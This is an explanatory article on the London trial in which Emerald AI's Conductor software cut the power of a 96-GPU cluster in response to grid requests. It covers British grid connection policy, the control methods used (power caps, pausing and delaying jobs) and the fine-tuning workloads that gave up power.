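# How Emerald Conductor adjusted GPU cluster power in the National Grid trial

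## What was tested in London, and why the grid operator wanted it

Emerald Conductor is software that raises and lowers an AI data centre's electricity use in response to requests from the grid. In December 2025 its maker, the American company Emerald AI, ran it for five days on 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra graphics processors (GPUs) at a new London data centre owned by the cloud company Nebius. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, sent the site 22 requests to change its power use, some without warning. The cluster met every request, cutting power by up to 40%, sometimes in under a minute, while the highest-priority jobs kept running at nearly full speed. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius published the results in March 2026 in *Power-Flexible AI Factories*. A follow-on paper in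 June, *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), presented them again and added a trial in the United States.

National Grid's press release, *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, counts more than 200 simulated "grid events", while the partners' report counts 22 dispatch events. A dispatch event is one request from the grid side, stating how far power must fall, when, how quickly and for how long. One event can contain many power targets, which are single levels that the cluster must reach or hold, and the partners count over 200 of those. Williams and colleagues use both numbers in the same paper, but 22 is the number of separate requests.

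### Power, energy and 96 processors

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts or kilowatts (kW). Energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). At full load, the London cluster drew about 130 kW, so it used about 130 kWh in an hour. The partners compare this to the power used by 400 British households, an average of about 325 watts each over day and night. A household seldom draws exactly its average. With a 3 kW kettle on, it draws about ten times as much for a few minutes.

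Fuel use depends on total energy, but cables and transformers have to carry the highest power that customers draw at the same moment, however briefly. A 30% cut removes 39 kW from the London cluster but saves only 0.65 kWh if it lasts one minute. A 10% cut lasting ten hours saves 130 kWh, though it removes only 13 kW. A network company that is short of capacity for an hour on a winter evening would value the 39 kW reduction regardless of how much energy it saves.

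A GPU is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of neural networks. Large models need more than one chip, so operators link GPUs through a fast network into a cluster, and a single training job can keep many of them busy for hours or weeks. Almost all the electricity they use turns into heat. Nebius puts 32 GPUs in a rack, so the trial's 96 GPUs occupied three racks of about 43 kW each. Dividing the total of 130 kW by 96 gives about 1.35 kW per GPU, which includes the chip and its share of the ordinary processors, network equipment and storage, but not the building's cooling. This is an average based on round numbers and doesn't show the chip's maximum power. At the same rate, a 100 megawatt (MW) site would hold about 74,000 GPUs, excluding cooling. Williams and colleagues put large AI sites at tens to hundreds of megawatts and expect gigawatt (1,000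 MW) sites to follow.

The partners ran the trial while Nebius was bringing the building online. Emerald AI and Nebius chose the jobs to resemble commercial work and kept the cluster continuously busy with them.

### Why planners assume the worst hour

The law requires British grid planners to assume that a large industrial customer will draw its full capacity even in extreme conditions such as a winter evening peak, according to the partners' report. The network must also withstand the sudden loss of a big power station or a transmission line. Planners therefore count a planned 200 MW data centre as drawing the full 200 MW at the worst hour of the year, after such a loss. If total demand exceeds what the local network can carry, the customer waits for a new line or substation, which takes years of design, planning approval and construction.

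For most of the year the same network has room to spare. When National Grid announced its partnership with Emerald AI before the trial, it said that capacity is typically available outside events such as hot summer days and cold winter storms. Adshead, in *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling*, quotes the National Grid executive Steve Smith, who told a conference that most electricity systems run at "probably 30% of capacity" over a year. Smith's argument doesn't depend on that offhand figure being precise. A network's costs are largely fixed, so if new customers buy more electricity through the same wires, each unit carries a smaller share of those costs and everyone's charges can fall. The argument holds only if the new customers reduce their demand during the few hours when capacity is short, because otherwise the network company has to build more.

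What National Grid wanted from London, then, was evidence that a data centre could be relied on to step back.

### Firm connections, non-firm connections and paid flexibility

A connection agreement sets out what supply a customer can expect in that worst hour. Under a firm connection, which most data centres apply for, the network is built to supply the customer's full capacity at any time, including during system stress and standard faults. Under a non-firm connection, the operator may cut the customer's supply by up to 100% when the system is short of capacity, typically without compensation. In exchange, the customer can usually connect sooner, because the network company doesn't have to finish every reinforcement first.

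Paid flexibility is a separate arrangement, open to both firm and non-firm customers. The customer sells a measurable reduction in power use, which the partners' report defines by response time, ramp rate (how fast power falls), size, duration and number of events per year. A non-firm customer cannot sell a reduction while the operator is already curtailing its supply.

A 200 MW data centre with a firm connection can draw its full 200 MW at six o'clock on a January evening. With a non-firm connection, it may have to cut its draw to zero at that hour without payment. Under a flexibility contract, it might agree to reduce its draw by 80 MW for two hours in return for payment.

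The London tests resemble the flexibility contract much more than the standard non-firm agreement. No request exceeded a 40% cut, whereas under a non-firm agreement the operator may cut a site's supply entirely. The site would then need its own generators or batteries to cover the rest, or would have to negotiate a minimum supply. The partners nevertheless place non-firm access first among their proposed reforms, ahead of a better-paid flexibility market and tariffs that vary with grid conditions. They also say planners can count on flexible load only if it is "repeatable, enforceable, and verifiable". A five-day trial can provide measurements and some evidence of repeatability, but enforcement depends on contracts and regulation that Britain is still writing.

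### The connection queue

Customers who want a large grid connection in Britain join a queue. Contracted demand in that queue grew from 41 gigawatts (GW) in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to *Our response to the recent surge in demand connection applications* (2025), a letter from the energy regulator, Ofgem. Nearly all the growth was on the high-voltage transmission network, where the total rose from 17 to 97 GW. On the local distribution networks, it rose from 24 to 29 GW.

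Data centres accounted for about 73 GW of this, across some 315 projects, according to Ofgem's July consultation, *Curate* (2026). Peak demand for the whole of Great Britain was 45 GW. The newest figure, from an Ofgem analysis of 7 December 2026, is 75.8 GW across 373 projects, with 8.2 GW due to connect by 2030. Campbell (2026) quotes it in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*, written for the campaign group Foxglove. The 150% in that title is based on a government figure of 51.5 GW for peak demand in the United Kingdom; against Ofgem's 45 GW it would be 168%. The average project in the December count is about 203 MW, some 1,500 times the size of the London cluster.

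Developers will not build all 73 GW in the queue, which Ofgem estimates would cost £693 billion, around 23% of Britain's annual GDP. Ofgem explains that a place in the queue costs very little, while land with planning permission and a grid connection sells for far more than land without them. A developer can hold places for several sites and need to sell only one. At least 9 GW of the data centres in the transmission queue began as battery projects and changed their applications between May 2024 and August 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *The new race for power* cites a system operator survey in which 71 data centres, totalling about 20 GW, had a final investment decision.

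A serious project can therefore be stuck because speculative projects are ahead of it in the queue or because the network has no spare capacity at peak. Flexible computing helps only with the capacity shortage. Ofgem has been reforming demand connections with the government and the system operator since early 2026, and the reform addresses both problems under three headings.

"Curate" is about the speculative projects. Ofgem proposed that data centres above 40 MW put up a returnable commitment of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW, or roughly £24 million to £71 million for a 100 MW site, which they would forfeit if they dropped out. Developers would also have to show at set stages that they had a credible customer, long-lead electrical equipment on order, and the money and skills to finish. Ofgem planned to decide on both measures later in 2026. Under "Plan", the UK government intends to publish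 a list of strategically important projects, including those in its AI Growth Zones, and move them to the front of the queue as capacity becomes available. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* warn that uncertainty over the conditions for faster connections could complicate developers' investment decisions.

The London results are relevant to the last heading, "Connect". Ofgem's *Connect Update* (June 2026) describes several ways for a data centre to connect before the network is ready to give it full power at all times. Its capacity could rise in phases over some years. It could accept a non-firm connection, possibly a new type called the "N-1 connection", which departs from the security standard that network companies normally follow. It could also volunteer to adjust its power use. Developers told Ofgem that they can design this flexibility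 into a new site and might do so in return for an earlier connection date. They also said that data centres for AI training may manage it better than cloud data centres.

The contested proposal is a backstop power to curtail data centres whether or not they have agreed to it. Ofgem argues that nobody can forecast data centre demand well, so without a backstop the system operator must plan cautiously and connect fewer sites. Data centre operators reply that compulsory cuts make a project harder to finance, and industry wants non-firm connections to stay voluntary, with a clear path to a firm one. Both positions depend on how often the cuts would happen and how much work data centres would lose, and Ofgem expected its modelling to give only a range for their frequency. It planned to consult on the backstop in autumn 2026.

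Until these rules change, flexibility gives a developer little advantage in the queue. When the system operator reordered the queue in December 2025, the month of the trial, it put only about 13 GW of the 99 GW of transmission-connected demand on course for 2030. One possible reason, given in Wired-Gov's *UK energy regulators advance grid connections reforms*, is that many projects had agreements with both firm and non-firm parts, and only the firm agreements received priority.

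### The partners and their interests

National Grid is only loosely a "grid operator". Its subsidiary National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) owns the lines and substations of the high-voltage network in England and Wales, while a separate public body, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), balances supply and demand from minute to minute. NESO would normally issue the call to shed load in an emergency, but it was not one of the London partners. NGET and EPRI wrote the requests, modelling several on past incidents, and entered them in an online portal Emerald AI had built. The trial therefore tested how the cluster responds to an instruction, but not how that instruction would get from NESO's control room to a data centre.

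The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran the trial as part of DCFlex, its programme on how data centres can support the grid. DCFlex launched in October 2024, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the field. Data centre operators, technology suppliers, researchers and policymakers take part. National Grid joined through Ofgem's Network Innovation Allowance, which funds projects meant to speed up decarbonisation and cut costs for consumers.

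Nebius provided the cluster and readings from its rack power meters. NVIDIA made the GPUs and the tool that reports their power use. Emerald AI supplied the control software, collected the measurements and built the model that estimates the power of a whole rack.

Two of the partners also own part of Emerald AI. National Grid Partners, the group's investment arm, invested before the trial, and NVentures, NVIDIA's venture capital arm, had invested by the time National Grid announced the results. Steve Smith, who speaks for National Grid on the trial, is president of National Grid Partners and the group's chief strategy and regulation officer. NVIDIA has a further interest because a shortage of grid connections limits how many GPUs its customers can install. The partners' report has 19 authors and the follow-on paper has 18, and 13 on each are Emerald AI staff.

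These interests are a reason for caution about the partners' larger claims, such as the estimate that flexible data centres could return more than 2 GW to the British grid when needed. The power measurements are more reliable, because Nebius's meters recorded the racks' power independently of Emerald AI's model, at intervals of 20 seconds and one minute.

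## How Conductor turns a grid request into lower GPU power

Conductor runs between the grid company and the computers. Williams and colleagues describe three parts: a grid interface that receives requests, an orchestration layer that chooses which jobs to slow or stop, and a power model that estimates how much power the cluster is using and would use after a change. All three parts would handle a hypothetical request for a 30% cut with no notice, one minute to ramp down, a two-hour hold and five minutes to ramp back up.

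### What a request contains

NGET and EPRI used Emerald AI's portal to enter the notice period, the size of the cut as a percentage, the time allowed for ramping down and for ramping up, and the length of the event. The general request format that Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius set out also allows a target in kilowatts. Slides that Emerald AI presented to the Energy Systems Integration Group, an engineering association, show that two requests had no notice or ramp time. For those requests, the cluster had to cut its power as fast as it could.

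The grid interface converts these entries into power targets. A 30% cut from 130 kW is 39 kW, so the cluster must hold 91 kW for two hours. The one-minute ramp could become six targets, ten seconds apart and each 6.5 kW below the last.

A percentage cut also needs a baseline. The example uses a steady 130 kW, but jobs on a real cluster start and stop, so the power at the moment of the request may differ from the average over the previous hour. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the utilities in Emerald AI's earlier trial in Phoenix, Arizona, measured cuts from the average load. A commercial contract would have to specify the baseline, because a higher one makes any cut look larger.

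NVIDIA's *DSX Flex 1.7.0*, a later specification for messages between grid-service companies and data centres, handles requests differently. The sender gives a power limit in watts, kilowatts or megawatts, with a start time and an optional end time. Without an end time, the limit stays in force until another replaces it. The format has no field for a percentage or a ramp time, so the sender must work out the kilowatts and, for a gradual ramp, send a series of limits. Each message carries a digital signature that lets the data centre check who sent it. If two requests overlap, the one scheduled more recently takes precedence, according to NVIDIA's developer guide, *Managing Power Constraints*. For example, if an operator has limited a site to 6 MW from four to seven o'clock and then schedules 8 MW from five to six, the site may draw 8 MW for that hour.

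DSX Flex also covers what happens when measured power exceeds the limit. The data centre's software sends an alert, and an excess of more than 20% counts as critical. The alert lists GPUs or servers to cap, throttle or suspend, in order of priority, and separate infrastructure software can apply those cuts directly to the hardware. The London accounts describe only Conductor's own control of the cluster, without a second layer of this kind.

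### From a target to a plan

To bring the cluster down to 91 kW, Conductor gets a list of running jobs from Slurm, a widely used program that queues jobs on computing clusters and assigns processors to them. Slurm already holds a priority for each job, which Conductor uses to sort jobs into flexibility tiers, defined by how much slowdown the users accept. Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, said in the *Cleaning Up* podcast episode *Can We Stop Data Centres Breaking The Grid?* (2026) that customers label each job with a priority from 0 to 100, and that Conductor slows the more flexible jobs to meet the grid's request. He acknowledged that such labels are not yet an industry standard.

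Conductor then predicts how much power each action would save and how much it would slow the job. It picks a combination that reaches the target without breaking the jobs' service-level agreements (SLAs), which are promises to users about speed or availability. It sends the commands, measures the result and corrects any difference from the target. The cycle has to continue throughout the event because Conductor did not know the job schedule in advance in London. The cluster's power drops when a job finishes and rises again when Slurm gives the empty GPUs to the next job.

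Sivaram calls the decision-making software "AI agents", but the technical accounts describe more conventional parts: a predictive power model, a controller and, in the Phoenix paper, explicit rules for dividing up a power reduction.

Colangelo and colleagues also describe how Conductor applied its decisions in Phoenix, where it was a central program written in Python. It put new settings into a shared memory store, which a small management program on each server watched. When a new power limit appeared, the management program ran the NVIDIA command that sets it. Conductor started and stopped jobs through the MosaicML scheduler, rather than through Slurm as in London.

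### Four ways to lower a cluster's power

The most direct control is the power cap, a limit in watts on what a GPU may draw. The cap is set through NVIDIA's System Management Interface (nvidia-smi), which also reported GPU power in London. According to NVIDIA's manual for the tool, only an administrator can change the cap, and its value must lie between the minimum and maximum that the device reports. A cap has no effect on a GPU that is already drawing less than the limit, such as one drawing 700 W under an 800 W cap.

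When the cap does bind, the GPU lowers its clock frequency and its voltage. A clock sets the pace at which a chip carries out operations, and a slower clock lets the chip run at a lower voltage. The power that a chip uses to switch its circuits is roughly

power = constant × voltage² × frequency.

If voltage and frequency both fall by 10%, this part of the power falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73% of its earlier level. The actual reduction is smaller because voltage can't always fall as far as frequency and some of a chip's power doesn't depend on the clock. Because of this relationship, a moderate cap still usually reduces a GPU's power by a larger percentage than its speed.

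Colangelo and colleagues describe the overhead of changing a cap as negligible, but the power doesn't fall instantly. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Nvidia-smi -pl safe throttling limit* explains that the GPU smooths the change internally, but gives no figure for the delay. Software can set caps precisely, in watts, and differently for each job. Within one training job, it makes sense to cap all the GPUs alike. They usually work in step and exchange results after each round, so one slow GPU makes the others wait.

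Pausing a job removes much more power at once, because its GPUs fall to a low but nonzero idle power. Before a training job stops, it has to write a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its progress, or it will lose the work done since the last one. In Phoenix, the management software could tell a job to save a checkpoint immediately before it stopped. Writing the checkpoint delays the drop in power, and loading it again delays the restart. Colangelo and colleagues treated this overhead as negligible because grid events are infrequent and training jobs often run for days or weeks. It would matter more if requests came several times a day, or if the whole cut had to be complete within thirty seconds. Pausing also gives only coarse control over power, because it stops a whole job at a time.

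The scheduler can also delay a job that hasn't started. This doesn't reduce power immediately, but it leaves GPUs idle as other jobs finish. The delayed job needs no checkpoint because it has no progress to save. In most of the London experiments, some jobs started and finished several times an hour, so GPUs became free fairly quickly. For the long events, Williams and colleagues report that the controller moved flexible jobs to off-peak periods. The user waits longer for a result, but the job can run at normal speed once it starts.

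Changing the number of GPUs a job uses adjusts power in smaller steps than pausing the whole job, but in larger steps than a power cap, which can change power by a few watts. A job that moves from 64 GPUs to 48 continues more slowly, and the other 16 go idle. A training job has to save a checkpoint and restart at its new size, and not every program can run on an arbitrary number of GPUs.

Williams and colleagues list capping GPU power, pausing jobs and delaying jobs as the London system's typical actions. They mention resizing jobs only as something modern clusters can do, and its use with Conductor appears in the Phoenix paper. None of the London accounts gives each control's share of the reduction. Power caps were probably the main control for requests without notice, since they take effect without a checkpoint. Delays suit long events, when the controller has hours to let running jobs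 finish.

### Estimating rack power from GPU readings

The grid target applies to the whole cluster, but Conductor's caps apply only to the GPUs. The London GPUs were NVIDIA B300s, according to Emerald AI's slides. Oladimeji (2025) reports in *Nebius Launches Nvidia GPU Cluster in London, UK* that Nebius puts B300s into servers of its own design at the London-area site. Supermicro, which also builds servers with the B300, lists the chip's rated power as 1,100 W. At that rating, 96 of them would draw 105.6 kW, leaving about 24 kW or more of the full load of about 130 kW for the other equipment in the racks.

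The larger the share of power that stays fixed, the more the GPUs have to cut. Suppose the GPUs in the invented example draw 100 kW and everything else draws a constant 30 kW. The full 39 kW reduction must then come from the GPUs, so their power has to fall by 39%, to 61 kW. The average GPU drops from about 1,040 W to 635 W. A 40% cut in total power, the deepest in London, would take 52 kW from the GPUs' 100 kW.

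To keep to 91 kW, Conductor has to track total power from moment to moment. nvidia-smi reported GPU power every few seconds but left out the rest of the rack. Nebius's meters covered the whole rack but were too slow to guide adjustments, because even a reading every 20 seconds gives only two readings during a 40-second reduction.

Emerald AI therefore trained a model on past readings from Nebius's meters to estimate total rack power from GPU power readings. Conductor used these estimates to control power during events, and the partners later compared them with the meter readings.

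The formula is not public, but a simple invented version shows why the rest of the rack matters:

rack power = 20 kW + 1.1 × GPU power.

Here 20 kW is constant, and each kilowatt of GPU power adds 0.1 kW elsewhere, for example in processors that feed data to the GPUs. At 100 kW of GPU power, the total is 130 kW, as before. To bring the total down to 91 kW, GPU power now needs to fall only to about 64.5 kW. A controller that wrongly treated the other 30 kW as constant would cut GPU power to 61 kW. The cluster would then draw about 87 kW, which meets the grid's request but slows the jobs more than necessary.

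Other researchers have published simple models of the GPUs themselves. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) estimates a GPU's power from its utilisation, a measure of how busy it is:

GPU power = idle power + (rated power − idle power) × utilisation.

With an illustrative idle power of 100 W, a B300 at 60% utilisation would draw 100 + 1,000 × 0.6, or 700 W. This estimate is useful when an operator has records of utilisation but not of power. It would be unreliable for a controller that sets power caps, because a capped GPU can be busy all the time and still draw far less than its rating. Conductor measures GPU power directly, so it doesn't need to estimate current power, but it does need to predict power after the next command.

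### Reacting and predicting

A controller can work without prediction by measuring power, comparing it with the target, lowering the caps a little and measuring again. Engineers call this closed-loop control, and a thermostat works the same way. *Coordinating GPU Data Centers and Power Grid Regulation Service* (2026) describes EcoCenter, an independent research system with this type of loop. Its monitor samples the power of GPUs and ordinary processors and sends the readings to a controller every second. The controller can cap GPU power through nvidia-smi, or the equivalent tool for AMD chips, and can also reduce the number of cores a job may use within a GPU.

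A loop that only reacts must trade speed against stability. If it lowers the example cluster by 2 kW at a time and waits five seconds for each result, it needs 20 steps, or 100 seconds, to remove 39 kW, which misses the one-minute deadline. Larger steps are faster, but if the controller acts again before the readings show the last change, it cuts too much, then raises power too far, and the power can swing back and forth around the target.

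If Conductor already has a good estimate of how each job responds to a cap, it can skip most of that search and go almost directly to the settings for 91 kW. If the measured power is then 93 kW, the loop only has to correct the remaining 2 kW.

Jobs differ in this response even when they use the same chips. Under a new cap of 700 W per GPU, for example, a job that has been drawing 1,050 W per GPU would save 350 W. A job that spends much of its time waiting for data and draws a steady 750 W would save only 50 W. Emerald AI calls these patterns of response "power signatures". In Phoenix, the team measured each job before the experiments and put the profiles into the Emerald Simulator, a program that recommended the actions. In London, Conductor built the signatures during the trial by recording how types of job responded to capping and pausing. The partners write that this moved the system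 from reactive towards predictive control and helped it allocate power to unfamiliar jobs.

They don't say how large the improvement was, for instance by comparing errors on the first and last days. The conditions also favoured learning. The scheduler drew jobs at random from a short list of models, so similar jobs kept recurring. A cloud company that rents GPUs to many customers would run a wider variety of jobs, including more whose response Conductor had never recorded.

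In Phoenix, the Simulator's predictions had a root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily, of 4.52% of average power. The same relative error on a 130 kW cluster would be about 5.9 kW, which is tolerable for a requested cut of 39 kW but nearly half of a 10% cut (13 kW). The Phoenix figure comes from different GPUs and a different set of jobs, so it doesn't measure accuracy in London. It shows why the controller has to keep measuring power after making a prediction.

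### Sharing a cut among jobs

Once Conductor has an estimate of how much power each action would save, it chooses which jobs to slow. Colangelo and colleagues tested two rules for this choice. The greedy rule starts with the most flexible jobs and slows them as much as it can before moving to the next, which keeps the number of affected jobs small. The fair rule spreads the slowdown over all jobs in proportion to each job's tolerance. Under either rule, a job that accepts no slowdown keeps its full speed as long as the other jobs can provide the required power reduction.

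In the same invented example, suppose three jobs share the 100 kW of GPU power. Job A has high priority, draws 20 kW and may lose up to 10% of its speed. Job B has medium priority, draws 40 kW and may lose up to 50%. Job C has low priority, draws 40 kW and may lose up to 75%. Assume for simplicity that a job loses the same share of its speed as of its power, and that the rest of the rack again draws a constant 30 kW. Within those limits, caps can save at most 2 kW from A, 20 kW from B and 30 kW from C, or 52 kW in total. Meeting the request takes 39 kW, which is 75% of that total, so under the fair rule each job contributes 75% of its maximum saving.

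| Job | GPU power before | Greedy rule, caps only | Fair rule, caps only | Pause C, then cap B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (high priority) | 20 kW | No cut | 1.5 kW less, 7.5% slower | No cut |
| B (medium priority) | 40 kW | 9 kW less, 22.5% slower | 15 kW less, 37.5% slower | 4 kW less, 10% slower |
| C (low priority) | 40 kW | 30 kW less, 75% slower | 22.5 kW less, about 56% slower | 35 kW less, stopped |
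| All jobs | 100 kW | 39 kW less | 39 kW less | 39 kW less |

The last column assumes that C's idle GPUs still draw 5 kW and that C's limit applies to its average speed over six hours, similar to how the Phoenix trial defined tolerance. A two-hour stop then reduces C's work by a third, well within the 75% limit. If the request had been for a 10% cut, or 13 kW, pausing C would have removed 22 kW more than needed, and Conductor could have kept C running under a cap instead.

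Hardware can rule out some of these choices. If C's GPUs start at about 1,040 W each, a 75% reduction leaves 260 W per GPU. If that is below the chip's minimum power limit, the software cannot set it and has to pause or resize the job.

In the table, both rules for caps reduce the total work by the same amount, because the example assumes that each watt removed has the same effect. On the real GPUs in Phoenix, however, the first reductions in the cap slowed jobs only a little, and deeper ones slowed them progressively more. Taking a moderate amount of power from many GPUs therefore loses less work than taking a large amount from a few. The Phoenix results fit this, since caps under the fair rule gave the highest average throughput of all the combinations that the team tested. Pausing under the greedy rule affected the fewest jobs. The team judged that a mixture of caps and pauses under the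 fair rule gave the best compromise between throughput and the number of jobs affected.

An operator might reasonably choose any of them. A company that trains its own models may care most about total work done. A cloud company that has to compensate each customer whose job runs slowly may prefer to disturb as few customers as possible, even if less total work gets done.

It is unclear which rule Conductor followed in London. Williams and colleagues write that it applied caps and delays mainly to lower-priority jobs, which sounds close to a greedy rule. Sivaram told Cleaning Up that performance fell in a "cascading way" from higher to lower priorities, which would also fit a rule based on proportional tolerance.

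Both rules depend on having flexible jobs to slow. Sivaram described a period during one London event when only high-priority jobs were running, and Conductor slowed one of them to avoid missing the grid's target. NVIDIA's developer guide describes a "best effort" strategy that puts the jobs first in a similar conflict. The software reduces power as far as it can without ending any jobs, and if that is not enough, the site misses its target. If a network planner leaves out a new transmission line because a data centre has promised to use less power when asked, the planner needs the target to take precedence over the jobs. The data centre's customers would have to accept that before they signed.

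### Returning to full power

The last entry in the request covers the end of the event. The example cluster has five minutes to return from 91 kW to 130 kW, so it may add 7.8 kW a minute. Conductor can raise the caps in steps, restart paused jobs from their checkpoints and let the scheduler start delayed jobs.

If many sites finish an event at the same moment and start their postponed jobs at once, demand on the grid jumps just as the operator expects relief. The utilities in Phoenix therefore required the cluster to ramp back up over 15 minutes and stay below its earlier baseline afterwards. In London the partners kept the cluster continuously busy, which limited the risk of a rebound above the earlier level. GPUs that were already working near their rated power had little room to draw more, so postponed jobs would mostly lengthen the queue.

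## Which jobs ran in London, and which gave up power

The jobs running on the London cluster determined how much power Conductor could cut and whose work that would affect. Most or all of them were fine-tuning jobs. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a vast amount of data and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples to improve it at a particular task. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius list five models, all publicly downloadable.

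| Model | Developer | Works with | Training in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 20B | OpenAI | Text | Full-parameter supervised fine-tuning |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | Text | Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | Text | Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Meta | Text and images | Full-parameter supervised fine-tuning |
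| Qwen 2.5-7B VL | Alibaba Cloud | Text, images and video | Full-parameter supervised fine-tuning |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. Full-parameter training adjusts all of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Methods that need less computation leave most of the parameters fixed and train a small addition. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to produce the better one.

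The number of GPUs a job needs depends largely on how many parameters its model has. The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions, except for Llama 4 Scout, which has about 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion at a time. A common rule of thumb for full-parameter training is 16 bytes of memory per parameter. By that rule, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 gigabytes, which fits on one B300, and a model with 70 billion needs 1,120 gigabytes, which requires at least four.

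### Why fine-tuning tolerates a slowdown

Training repeats one step thousands of times. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the software measures the errors and adjusts the parameters slightly. A GPU under a power cap takes longer over each step but does the same arithmetic. Suppose a job needs 1,000 steps of three seconds each, or 50 minutes. If a cap slows it by 20% for half an hour, it does 24 minutes' worth of work in that time and finishes six minutes late, but produces the same model. Williams and colleagues say of training in general that many jobs can slow down for a while without affecting the final model's accuracy. These jobs can also stop at a checkpoint and resume later.

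Jobs that give up power take longer, but a short delay often doesn't matter to the user. Sivaram told Cleaning Up that a customer fine-tuning a model for use next week or next month may not care if the job finishes an hour late. Some other jobs are less flexible than they look. In an August 2026 interview with Volts, an energy podcast, he mentioned benchmarking runs, which measure performance and give a wrong result if the software slows the GPU's clock halfway through.

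### A schedule drawn at random

To keep the cluster full, a scheduler launched a randomly chosen job from the list whenever enough GPUs were free. Conductor had no advance information about which job would come next, when it would start or how long it would run.

This makes a power target harder to hold. The invented cluster has to stay at 91 kW, with its GPUs capped at an average of 635 W. When a job using eight GPUs and about 5 kW ends, those GPUs go idle and the cluster falls below its target, which wastes computing capacity but doesn't harm the grid. The scheduler then gives the eight GPUs to a high-priority job that needs full power, about 8.3 kW. Conductor must quickly cut the other jobs' power by just over 3 kW in total, and another job may start or finish within minutes.

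The small size of the jobs made this easier. The partners report "dozens" of jobs running at once. Even two dozen jobs on 96 GPUs would average only four GPUs each, so a typical start or finish would change the cluster's power by about 4 kW, or 3%. With that many small jobs, some starts and finishes cancel each other out. A single training job on all 96 GPUs would be much harder to manage, because Conductor would have no other job to take power from, and most of the load would disappear when the job ended.

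Random scheduling also can't imitate customers. Emerald AI and Nebius picked the jobs, and according to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, the partners used a production cluster "taken out of active production operation for this testing". Nobody was paying for the results, though the models and the computation were real, and Sivaram calls the London jobs "real workloads". In its slides for the Energy Systems Integration Group, Emerald AI uses that phrase only for a later trial in Hillsboro, Oregon, where NVIDIA, rather than Emerald AI, defined the jobs, according to a March 2026 Emerald AI press release.

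The absence of customers in the London trial matters most for the job priorities. In commercial use, customers label their own jobs, and they have a reason to exaggerate because a job marked as urgent keeps its full speed. The trial team presumably labelled the London jobs itself and had no such reason. Unless flexible jobs are cheaper or urgent ones cost extra, customers could mark nearly everything as urgent and leave Conductor with few jobs to slow.

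### Which jobs slowed down

In the replay of the Euro 2020 match between England and Germany, Conductor throttled some of the lower-priority jobs when the cluster had to use less power as viewers switched on their kettles. The partners write that this happened "momentarily", but Emerald AI's slides show two reductions, one of 30 minutes around half-time and one of an hour at the end of the match. Either Conductor slowed different jobs in turn, or some jobs ran slowly for much of that time.

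The partners also write that high-priority jobs continued "without latency spikes". Latency is the delay before a response, and the term usually describes services that answer queries. For a fine-tuning job, the phrase could only mean that the steps did not suddenly take longer. Williams and colleagues use throughput, a more suitable measure, and report that the high-priority jobs in the same test stayed close to their normal rate.

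The long tests lasted two to ten hours, so Conductor had time to delay work as well as slow it. It postponed lower-priority jobs until off-peak hours, such as late at night, and capped others, while the most important jobs continued. No customer was waiting for any of the delayed jobs, so the trial could not show how often such a delay would cause a missed deadline.

Even the highest-priority jobs lost some performance. The partners put their performance in the ten-hour test at 98.8%. Sivaram told Cleaning Up that the shortfall came from the period when only high-priority jobs were running. As he remembered it, 12 of about 13 of them kept their full speed and one fell to about 96%.

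A busy cluster would hardly ever be left with only high-priority jobs by chance. If half of all jobs were high priority and 24 were running, the chance that all 24 were high priority would be about one in 17 million. Perhaps far fewer jobs were running at that moment. Conductor may also have changed the mix by holding back flexible jobs, which let the scheduler fill the free GPUs with high-priority ones. If so, delaying jobs early in a long event can use up the flexibility that Conductor needs later.

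The published accounts give less detail about the jobs during the emergency requests. The partners report that the cluster met a surprise request for a 40% cut while the highest-priority jobs kept their performance, but they don't describe what happened to the rest. If the cluster's power was divided as in the earlier example, the cut took 52 kW from GPUs that were drawing 100 kW. The jobs that kept their full speed could then have been using at most 48 kW of GPU power, even if Conductor stopped all the others. That limit would be lower if Conductor mainly capped the other jobs instead of stopping them, and slightly higher if the other equipment also used less power during the cut.

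This estimate is necessary because neither the partners nor Williams and colleagues have published what share of the jobs or GPUs fell into each priority class, how much slowdown was allowed in each class, or how many jobs Conductor paused rather than capped. For the Phoenix trial, Colangelo and colleagues published a table listing each job's number of servers and flexibility tier. A data centre operator would need the same information about London to judge whether its own mix of work could deliver a 40% cut.

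The partners' report includes a chart of each job's power during some of the live requests from National Grid and EPRI. Jobs start and stop throughout, and the partners highlight three of them as examples. They use the chart to show that this turnover did not cause the cluster to miss its power targets, not to explain which jobs gave up power. Sivaram said a similar graph, of every job's power and performance, "looks like chaos". He sees that as a reason to leave the decisions to software, since no human operator could make them fast enough.

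In another test, the cluster followed a signal that changed every five minutes with the carbon intensity of British electricity (the emissions per unit generated). The partners don't describe how this affected individual jobs. Caps would suit such a signal better than pauses, because each pause needs a new checkpoint.

### Inference and "critical workloads"

Sources differ on whether the London trial included inference, the use of a trained model to produce answers. The partners' report lists only training jobs. Williams and colleagues also list "batch inference pipelines", but don't name a model or give a number of jobs. Emerald AI's slides label the London site "AI Inference Clusters", which doesn't fit either job list.

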